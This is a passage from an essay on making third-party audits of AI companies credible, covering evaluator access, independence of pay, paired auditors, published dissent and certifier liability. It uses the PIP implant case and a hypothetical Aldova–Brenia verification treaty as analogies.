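Mowshowitz points out that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, since evaluators cannot see OpenAI's internal messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the agreements' published terms support much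 of the criticism. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

Publication rules affect how much the public can infer from an evaluator's silence. Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public can infer nothing from its silence about them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

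Staff also have to be willing to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three now say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things, though they may have a grievance. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues might now say less to evaluators.

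### Independence of pay and appointment

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, as medical device makers normally pay their notified bodies. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's model. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluating it, and the two also have a separate business partnership. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. Aldova and Brenia could avoid these ties by paying several years' budget in advance and choosing auditors by lot from an agreed list.

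An auditor who takes no money from the party it audits can still depend on that party for access. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies, and that this influenced the report. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. The commission's auditors should therefore have a treaty right to see the records. Brenia could still deliver the records slowly, or reject every nominee with a reputation for being difficult.

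### Paired representatives and published dissent

An Aldovan and a Brenian auditor who checked the verifier separately would be more convincing than either alone. If each reported 80 per cent of flaws and their misses were independent, at least one of them would report 96 per cent of flaws. In the invented example, a legislator's confidence would then rise to 98 per cent if neither reported a flaw. If they used the same methods and missed the same flaws, it would stay at 92 per cent, the same as with one auditor. Both might also want the treaty to survive, and agree to keep quiet about a flaw that would end it.

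Each representative should be free to publish a disagreement. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and wrote that the part did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Because METR was willing to publish this, its agreement with other Anthropic reports means more.

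On a joint commission, a Brenian auditor might dissent from every finding against Brenia because her government expected it. Aldova would then learn as little from her dissent as from the spokeswoman's calm. But if the auditor agreed that the vaccine plant looked suspicious, that would be very strong evidence. An Aldovan auditor who conceded that the verifier had been unfair to Brenia would be equally convincing. To protect auditors from pressure at home, the treaty should give them long terms and forbid their governments to recall them.

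### The right to refuse to certify

A certifier's approval is informative only if the certifier sometimes refuses. By its own account, TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates as soon as the fraud came to light in March 2010, when the suspension could no longer warn anyone. Even a timely refusal may achieve little if it stays private, because the manufacturer can go to another certifier. In its risk report pilot, METR offered companies a "silent exit", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity. This may have persuaded some to take part, but it also meant outsiders could learn nothing from a company's absence.

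The commission could deal with this by requiring the chief auditor to publish a statement on the first of every month. If she could not vouch for the verifier, she would have to say so or leave out the usual sentence, and everyone would notice. Similarly, the August report on OpenAI opens with a statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions except those noted in the text. The investigators would have had to qualify that statement if it had been untrue. Its usefulness depends on how serious a redaction must be before they have to qualify it. METR's risk report says that companies removed several interesting supporting details without triggering a qualified statement.

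A refusal can also be ambiguous. "I cannot certify this" might mean that the auditor found a hidden loyalty or that Brenia's records arrived late. Newspapers would assume she had found a hidden loyalty, so she should have to give her reason. That requirement might make her hesitate to refuse over a minor gap.

### Penalties for false assurance

O'Neill suggested that people can give good evidence of their trustworthiness by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises a refund. A certifier that pays for its mistakes does something similar. But the penalty for PIP's implants came very late. In January 2026 the Toulon court made the first final awards against TÜV Rheinland, giving 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Until then the women had received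 only provisional payments, and the auditors who visited PIP may have changed jobs long ago. Someone auditing the verifier might likewise reasonably expect to retire before anyone learned whether the vaccine plant was innocent.

Heavy penalties can also make assurances less useful. Suppose the auditor in the invented example is so afraid of missing a flaw that she also reports flaws in 30 per cent of sound systems. She would raise 240 true alarms and 210 false ones, so only 53 per cent of her alarms would be right. The treaty could avoid this by punishing her for misdescribing what she had checked or ignoring obvious warning signs, and not simply for being wrong. The French courts took a similar approach when they blamed TÜV Rheinland for overlooking the gel purchases. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* concludes that a manufacturer's fraud may not excuse a certifier if a thorough inspection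 could have uncovered it.

### Authority matched to blame

An auditor should answer only for what she has the power to check, or she becomes another moral crumple zone. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the Cour de cassation held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the circumstances, that might have revealed the defect. The chief auditor would need the power to inspect the work of the commission's engineers in the same ways.

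Formal powers are of little use to representatives without enough staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and still leave something unreviewed. Six auditors with full access to the verifier's records would have the same problem, and their wide powers would make it easier to blame them for whatever they had not read. Their contract should therefore let them publish which records they had examined and how many they had not, and limit their liability accordingly.
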